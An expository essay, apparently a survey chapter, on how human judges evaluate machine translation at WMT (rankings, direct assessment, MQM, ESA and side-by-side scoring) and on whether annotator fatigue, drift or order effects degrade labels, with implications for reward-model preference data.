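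A system's results also depended on which other systems it was shown with. A system compared only with the best ones is at a disadvantage, as Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive ESA*. Statistical models can correct for this, and from 2014 WMT used TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate video-game players. It estimates each system's ability from its results and the strength of its opponents. But Zouhar and colleagues object that these estimates are harder to interpret than a simple average.

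The number of system pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems. Eight systems make 28 pairs, and 18 systems, the target for each language pair in 2025, make 153. If annotators rank 1,000 random sets of five, they compare each pair about 357 times when there are eight systems and 65 times when there are 18. The standard error of a system's share of wins against one other system rises from 2.6 to 6.2 percentage points. TrueSkill and similar models lessen this problem because they also use indirect evidence, such as both systems' results against a third. With these models, the annotation work grows roughly in proportion to the number of systems, as it does with scores.

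Rankings didn't solve the problem of low agreement either. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence and reported that different annotators didn't agree particularly well even on which of two translations was better. Annotators who judged the same pair twice also had low agreement with themselves.

Some of this was probably due more to the annotators than to the method. Many were developers of competing systems who judged translations as part of their participation. When translation students later repeated the 2013 ranking task for English–German, they agreed more with each other and with themselves, and declared fewer ties. Their ranking of the systems differed only slightly from the official one.

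### One translation and a slider

In 2016 WMT tried direct assessment alongside rankings. Annotators saw one translation at a time and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how well the translation expressed the meaning of a human translation. The two methods put the systems in much the same order, and direct assessment became the official method the next year.

Ranking and scoring put the systems in similar orders, so the reasons to prefer scores lay elsewhere. An average score shows how good a system is, while a rank shows only how it did against that year's competitors. Scoring also doesn't require comparing every system with every other. And because annotators judged each output against a human translation, they didn't need to know the original language, so WMT could hire crowd workers.

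To check the crowd workers, the organisers included deliberately damaged copies of some translations in direct assessment and discarded the work of anyone who didn't reliably score the damaged copies lower. They also corrected the scores for each annotator's average and spread. This correction is safer here than with conference reviewers because each annotator scored many translations from a mixture of systems.

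WMT changed the scale, the display, the checks and the annotators all at once when it adopted direct assessment, so the method's success doesn't show that raw scores from unchecked annotators would have done as well as rankings. Direct assessment also differed from the 2007 method, which had two coarse scales and almost no instructions.

### Marking errors before scoring

As translation systems improved, their remaining errors became harder to spot. When professional translators marked every error in some of the translations from WMT's 2020 campaign, their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. By 2023 WMT had replaced crowd workers from Mechanical Turk with professionals who compared each translation with the original text.

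The translators who marked every error used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators highlight each error, classify it (as a mistranslation or a grammar mistake, for instance) and mark it as major or minor. A formula, rather than the annotator, then produces the score. It subtracts penalties from zero, such as 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors would get −7.

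MQM is slow and needs trained experts. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) proposed a compromise, ESA, in which annotators highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, but don't classify them by type. They then score the translation from 0 to 100 with the errors still highlighted. ESA was 32% faster than MQM, and annotators agreed more, both with each other and with themselves. Scores calculated from the highlighted errors alone worked less well, so the annotators' overall scores added information beyond the errors they marked.

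ESA supports the 2019 GPT-2 team's idea of asking people about faults, but annotators can still overlook them. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, but those annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found. Other annotators who used ESA in the same study found 52% of them, so the method alone doesn't explain the low figure. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that annotations improved when the same person or someone else reviewed them.

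### The 2025 campaign

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. Annotators worked through documents from one system at a time, in tasks of about an hour. Each task mixed documents from several systems, so a lenient annotator would raise the scores of several systems instead of just one. Two annotators scored each segment, which was usually about 100 words long.

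The organisers dropped the usual quality checks because the checks cost too much and weren't reliable. Instead, every annotator for a given language completed the same control task, which the organisers could use to study how annotators differed in leniency and reliability. The official result was a plain average of the scores.

On the control tasks, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. It was 0.28 for English–Japanese and 0.23 for English–Chinese. These figures are a weak guide to which annotators were most careful, because a correlation also depends on how much the translations differ. Average scores for the Egyptian Arabic systems ranged from about 1 to 77, so annotators could easily tell good from bad. The Chinese systems all averaged between 70 and 89. In Maasai, even the human translation averaged less than 10. The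 correlations are also not directly comparable with the chance-corrected figures from 2007.

Annotators still calibrated their scores differently for at least one language. Serbian has two alphabets, and WMT had asked for Cyrillic. A researcher who reviewed the annotations found that some annotators had marked every word as an error because the translation was in the Latin alphabet, without looking for other mistakes. Their scores for these translations ranged from 10 to 90, even though they had all marked the same fault. A ranking would have hidden this disagreement if every system had used the Latin alphabet, but not if only some had.

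### Several translations side by side

One reason to show translations together, even if the annotator scores them individually, is that an annotator who finds an error in one may notice the same error in another. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared ordinary MQM with two side-by-side tasks. In the first, annotators marked the errors in both translations, which Zouhar and colleagues say produced better annotations than ordinary MQM. In the second, annotators compared the two translations without marking errors, which cost about a third less than MQM.

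Zouhar and colleagues then tested larger sets with ESA. Professional translators judged English–Japanese translations of 38 documents by nine systems and a human translator. They saw one, two, three or four translations at a time, marked the errors and scored each translation. Each of these four conditions used different documents. Some translations appeared twice, to measure how consistent each translator's judgments were.

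| Translations on the screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average difference between two annotators | Average difference when one annotator repeats | Gap between best and worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 22.4 points |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 18.7 points |
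| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 16.5 points |

When annotators saw three translations at once, they needed 31% less time per segment, and the difference between annotators was three points smaller. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three at once. Two of the translators said they could handle at most two, three said three, and one said four.

Showing annotators several translations together does save time, but some of the saving may come from less thorough work. They marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations than with one, although one argument for showing several is that it helps people find errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13%.

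The improvement in agreement is also less clear than it looks. Two annotators' scores differed by 15% less with three translations on the screen than with one, but the gap between the best and worst systems also shrank, by 17%. If people spread their scores less widely, their disagreements will shrink even if they are no better at telling translations apart. Zouhar and colleagues report that the overall score distribution was the same in all conditions, which counts against this explanation. But another of their measures, which doesn't depend on the spread of scores, hardly changed. When they repeatedly ranked the systems using only part of the data, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.80 for one translation on the screen and 0.81 for three.

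People's agreement with themselves didn't improve steadily either. It was worst with two translations and best with four.

Neighbouring translations had little effect on scores. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen, far less than the gaps between most systems. WMT shuffles the systems, so this effect shouldn't favour any of them. In a ranking, by contrast, a stronger translation always pushes a weaker one down a place.

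Better instructions helped about as much as showing several translations. In a smaller experiment with one translation at a time, the researchers compared ordinary ESA with their revised version, which had a longer tutorial, a scale in steps of five and a description of each score range. A score of 45 to 60, for example, meant the translation was usable only after substantial revision. These changes cut the average difference between annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points, although annotators took 11% longer.

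WMT adopted the new method for 2026, with three translations on the screen. *In the Blind* (2026), which describes one of the participating systems, reports that the released data contain 102,060 annotations by 383 people. That system came thirteenth of 44 when its developers averaged the scores of all segments, and twentieth when they averaged within each document before averaging across documents. It was weakest on transcripts of speech, which made up 20% of its segments but 66% of its documents. Scores are easier to average than rankings, but the order of systems can still depend on the averaging method.

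### Comparing systems is not comparing answers

WMT can tolerate noisy scores because its goal is to find which system is better on average. In the 2025 campaign, each system had about 200 segments per language pair. The margin of error in *In the Blind* implies that one system's scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points across segments. If one system is truly five points better than another, it will have the higher average over 200 segments about 97% of the time, even if the second annotator's scores add no information.

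Now suppose we want to know which of two answers to a single prompt is better, and one is again five points better. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, two annotators who scored the same translation by itself differed by 20 points on average. If their errors roughly follow a bell curve and a different person scores each answer, the better answer will get the higher score only about 58% of the time. If one person scores both, this rises to about 66%, because one person's repeated scores for the same translation differ by only about 10 points.

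A reward model learns from thousands of prompts, so it can also average out some of this noise. But its developers normally use only the differences between answers to the same prompt. They therefore lose more than WMT does when different people score those answers, and they gain less from knowing absolute quality, so they have good reason to have one annotator rank or score all the answers to a prompt.

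## Do annotators tire, and does it show in their labels?

Annotators' labels usually change only a little as they work, and it is hard to show that tiredness is the cause. Crowd workers who labelled images for months stayed about as accurate as at the start. People who score search results become slightly more generous with each hour of work. In one project, agreement between three annotators fell steeply over ten weeks, but probably more because they stopped working at the same time than because they were tired.

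### Four problems that look alike

People use the word "fatigue" for at least four things. An annotator's attention can fall during a session and recover after a rest. Boredom can build up over weeks and persist after a night's sleep. Some annotators cut corners on purpose to earn more per hour. Even an alert annotator's standards can drift, and a break would not correct that.

| Problem | Pattern that would reveal it |
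|---|---|
| Falling attention | More mistakes on items with known answers late in a session, and fewer after a break |
| Boredom | A rise in such mistakes over weeks, which short breaks don't reverse |
| Corner-cutting | Very short response times and long runs of one answer, especially where nobody checks |
| Drifting standards | Different answers to hidden repeats, mostly in one direction, while answers to clear-cut items stay right |

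Hidden repeats are items that a project shows an annotator a second time without saying so. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers on language technology, used 80 hidden repeats. Two annotators marked which examples were annoying. On the repeats, one gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise rather than a drifting standard.

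The second annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Tiredness should have changed it gradually within a batch, so the annotator's standard more likely changed between the two days.

Response times are harder to interpret, because people also speed up with practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelling times drop at the start of a session, and treats about the first 25 tweets as a separate phase. Fast answers also aren't necessarily worse. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles*, Chang, Yang and Igarashi told 12 people to label images quickly and 12 others to label the same images carefully. Both groups were right 97.6% of the time on handwritten digits.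 On pictures of clothing, the careful group was right 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the quick group. On very hard-to-read Japanese letters, the careful group took 82% longer and was not significantly more accurate.

Agreement can fall over a project just because the annotators change. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, annotators who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain this, and recruited everyone at once for later studies. On a graph of quality by date, the difference would have looked like fatigue among the original annotators.

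### Nine million annotations

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, looked for a decline in quality across nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk. Earlier experiments they cite gave them reason to expect one. In a US Air Force study of simulated long flights, airmen's mental performance kept falling during long mandatory shifts. In an experiment on data entry, people misjudged how much rest they needed and did worse after their breaks.

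The annotations came from workers who described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers in tasks of 50. The description job ran for nine months and the other two for three. Hata and colleagues followed the workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours, and compared the start of each person's work with the end. They measured accuracy for descriptions and questions as the share that a majority of other workers judged correct, and for checking as how often a worker agreed with the majority of three checkers.

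| Job | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The majority verdict was a steady yardstick. When new workers checked 15,000 items again six months later, they reached the same verdict on 99.3%.

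Hata and colleagues conclude that workers are extremely stable, which is fair for the two lower rows. In the top row, the 1.3-point drop means that mistakes rose from 2.1% to 3.4% of descriptions, an increase of more than half. Given how much workers varied, the drop is a little over two standard errors, so it may be real. But the improvement among checkers is just as large relative to its standard error.

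Accuracy also did not capture that workers' writing became more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word phrases in a worker's writing fell from 82% to 78% for descriptions and from 61% to 54% for questions. About 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers ended up writing nearly the same sentences for every image. Other workers approved these sentences because they were true.

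### Did the tired workers leave?

These workers could stop whenever they liked. Each row of the table compares the same people at the start and the end, so weak workers leaving can't have raised the final figures. But the table omits anyone who got tired and left after 60 tasks, and someone who left as soon as their work began to slip contributed little bad work.

Hata and colleagues showed in an experiment how readily workers quit. They hired 1,134 workers to check image descriptions, with three obvious test items hidden among every 58. They rejected the work of anyone whose accuracy on the last 30 test items fell below a threshold, unless they got all three items in the current task right. The threshold was 96% for some workers and 70% for others, and only half of the workers could see their rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference.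 But of the 267 workers who had to stay above 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

Those 200 weren't necessarily tired or careless. The 96% threshold allowed only one mistake in 30, and someone who gets 95% of test items right has a 45% chance of making at least two. The experiment was also short for most people. Annotators completed about ten tasks on average, or about 40 minutes of work, and fewer than a tenth reached the fiftieth.

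So the study is good evidence that people who choose their own hours don't get much worse over weeks or months. It is weaker evidence about employees with a daily quota, who can't stop when they want to. It also can't rule out a decline within each session, because the analysis divides a worker's whole career into percentages, and one slice can include both fresh mornings and tired evenings. Hata and colleagues cite the Air Force study as finding a decline during a shift but hardly any buildup of fatigue from one shift to the next, which suggests that this distinction matters.

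### One point an hour

In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) at Microsoft examined labelling within sessions. Annotators judged how well web pages answered Bing searches by choosing one of five grades from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A session ended when an annotator took a break of more than an hour.

| Factor | Average effect |
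|---|---|
| Time of day | from −3.8 to +2.7 points |
| Day of the week | from −1.0 to +1.2 points |
| Each hour of a session | +1.1 points |
| Each earlier page from the same website | +0.5 points |

As a session went on, annotators gave higher scores, varied them less from one page to the next, and worked faster. Thomas and colleagues think that tired annotators find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. These annotators were trained, regularly audited and paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

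The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't compare the late scores with correct ones. The rise was largest near the start and end of the working day, while at night people became harsher the longer they worked. If tiredness simply made people generous, the rise should have been largest at night. Thomas and colleagues suggest that fatigue combines with some underlying effect of the time of day.

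A one-point shift is small compared with the differences between annotators. Even after allowing for session length, their typical scores ranged from 7 to 79, and the middle half spanned 13 points. But two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so the time of day could determine which version scores higher if annotators judged one at four in the morning and the other after lunch.

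The first score in a session also influenced the next few. When someone began with "bad", later pages in that session were 9% more likely to get "bad" and 14% less likely to get "perfect". The influence faded after about ten pages.

The side on which a result appears can also affect which one people prefer. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained people two copies of a page of search results, one on a glaring green background. When the green copy was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced annotators comparing real results, being on the left raised a page's share by only about 2%. Annotators were also 0.3% less accurate for each additional kind of task they switched between in a day. Switching may not be the cause, since people might move on after doing badly at something.

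These results are compatible with those of Hata and colleagues. A worker can score a point more generously every hour and still recognise that a photo of a woman in a white dress doesn't show "a very tall sailboat", one of the test items.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

A steep fall in agreement does not by itself show that annotators were tired. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, with more than half of the fall between the fourth and fifth batches. Tweet length made almost no difference, so harder material is an unlikely cause.

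The students showed some signs of fatigue. They sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to less than 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest gain in speed came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. The average run of identical labels also grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were labelling on autopilot.

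Runs also arise by chance, though. If the tweets come in random order and an annotator gives each label to a share *p* of them, the average run is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum p^2}$$

If tweets came in random order, the final mix of labels in this dataset would produce runs of the same label averaging about 1.6 tweets. An attentive student who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85. The longer runs could therefore reflect a different batch of tweets or a broader idea of "neutral".

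The strongest pattern concerns timing:

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

In the early batches the students mostly worked at the same time. As tests and the end of the semester approached, they worked further apart in time, and in the last batch the average gap was more than 20 days. If agreement depended only on the gap, a batch with two-thirds of its tweets in the top row and the rest in the next two would score 0.92, and a batch entirely in the bottom row would score 0.65. The change in timing could therefore account for up to 27 of the 32 points, but it may account for less because the widest gaps came late in the project, when the students may also have been tired.

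Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of where the boundaries lie. That doesn't explain why agreement drops so sharply after one minute and then stays level for up to a day, since neither energy nor standards change that fast. Three people can label each of 901 tweets within a minute of one another only if they start together and keep pace. They may have been in the same room, talking. Abdulmumin and colleagues report that the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but didn't test whether they had other contact. Contact seems the simplest explanation for the agreement of 0.98, and drifting standards for at least part of the later decline. The students had discussed their disagreements in training just before the first batch, and their standards had weeks to diverge afterwards.

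Repeating some tweets without telling the students would have shown whether each student's labeling had changed. The paper recommends shared sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets in real time. If agreement was high because the students were in contact, such sessions would raise it further without improving the labels, because three people who confer provide little more evidence than one.

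### What came before

Labels can also depend on the order in which annotators see items. The doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes two such effects in experiments on hate speech. Annotators judged a tweet less hateful if it followed a more hateful one. In an experiment published in 2024, annotators also became less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on, a statistically significant but small effect.

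Beck mentions fatigue and learning as possible reasons for such changes over time. Annotators may also get used to offensive language. As with the rising scores at Microsoft, the labels shifted towards the verdict that nothing is wrong. That verdict probably takes the least effort to reach, but neither study can show that effort is the reason for the shift.

An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar effect in their own scoring. After several highly subjective texts in a row, they became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores. At Microsoft the effect went the other way, and scores moved towards the first one of the session. Thomas and colleagues mention earlier experiments on search results that conflict in the same way, so a project can't assume a direction when correcting for the effect.

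### Is ranking less tiring than scoring?

None of these studies compares how fast people tire when ranking with how fast they tire when scoring the same material. Transport researchers disagree even about whether people tire over a series of choices, as Bradley and Daly's 1994 result and the later reply to it show.

The InstructGPT team surveyed its annotators. Of the 19 who answered, six (31.6%) agreed that the task was repetitive and seven (36.8%) disagreed. These answers are weak evidence, because annotators who find a task repetitive don't necessarily do it worse, and those who hated the work may have left before the survey. The annotators also scored every output before ranking it, so the survey can't show whether either format is better.

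Format does affect how tiredness gets into the data. If an annotator scores moon answer A at the start of a session and answer B three hours later, and scores rise as they did at Microsoft, B gains about three points out of 100 that have nothing to do with its quality. Showing both answers on one screen removes this rise from the comparison because it affects them equally, whether the annotator scores or ranks them.

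If tired annotators stop making distinctions, this is harder to spot in rankings than in joint scores, where it would show up as ties. But a project could catch careless rankings by comparing them with the order of the candidates on the screen. If it shuffles four candidates, a ranking should match the screen order by chance about once in 24 times. Out of 240 rankings from the last hour of the day, about ten should match, so thirty matches would be a warning sign.

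A direct test would randomly assign annotators to rank or score the same sets of four candidates on the same screen, with unannounced repeats early and late in the session. The researchers would convert the scores to rankings and see which group's consistency fell more. They would need to compare the groups after equal numbers of sets and after equal hours, because annotators using the slower format would work longer to finish the same number of sets.

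### What helps

Randomizing the order of items is the easiest precaution, because it spreads the effects of tiredness and drift evenly across systems. It conflicts with active learning, in which a model selects the items it would learn most from. Those items may be unusually similar or difficult. Beck advises weighing the bias this introduces against what active learning saves.

Repeated labelling can show when something has gone wrong with the labels. In April 2021 a Bing quality score that usually moved by 0.1 points a day dropped by almost 1.5. Thomas and colleagues collected new labels, and the score returned to normal. The drop had coincided with the start of a religious festival in some of the annotators' countries, and the team suspects, but never confirmed, that annotators were tired or hungry.

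In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, strict quality thresholds mainly made people leave and did little to improve the quality of individual work. Motivating annotators may work better. Beck describes an experiment in which researchers told some annotators that their work would help medical research. These annotators were more willing to take part and did more and better work than people who got no explanation or were told that their labels would be thrown away. But the participants did each task only a few times, as Hata and colleagues point out, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sense of purpose lasts for months.

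The case for breaks and session limits rests more on common sense than on tests with annotators. Thomas and colleagues suggest that it may be worth capping the number of pages a person judges in a session or a day, but they didn't test this. The data-entry experiment suggests that annotators shouldn't set the length of their own breaks, since people tend to rest too little. It is also unclear how strict a cap should be. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) aimed to assign work according to people's mood and tiredness, but found no usable figures for how much fatigue harms performance and had to assume a value.

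Choosing annotators well may matter more than preventing fatigue. Hata and colleagues predicted a worker's accuracy at the end of the job from the first five tasks with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the overall average for everyone.

### Whether papers report the workload

Readers of a paper usually can't tell how much work each annotator did. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at major conferences and in a journal on language technology. Papers from 2022 to 2025 gave the total number of items for 85% of tasks, but the number each annotator judged for only 25%, up from 16% in the previous four years.

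Both workload figures are rough. When two people looked for the number of items per annotator in the same papers, their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.25, and the language model agreed no better with the final human answers. The search also favored papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and those papers may report more than others do.

A reader can sometimes work out the average workload from the totals, but an average doesn't show how much the busiest workers did, and they are the most likely to be tired. In each of the three jobs that Hata and colleagues studied, a fifth of the workers did about 90% of the work. The audit has no category for session length, breaks or item order, so it can't show how often papers report them.
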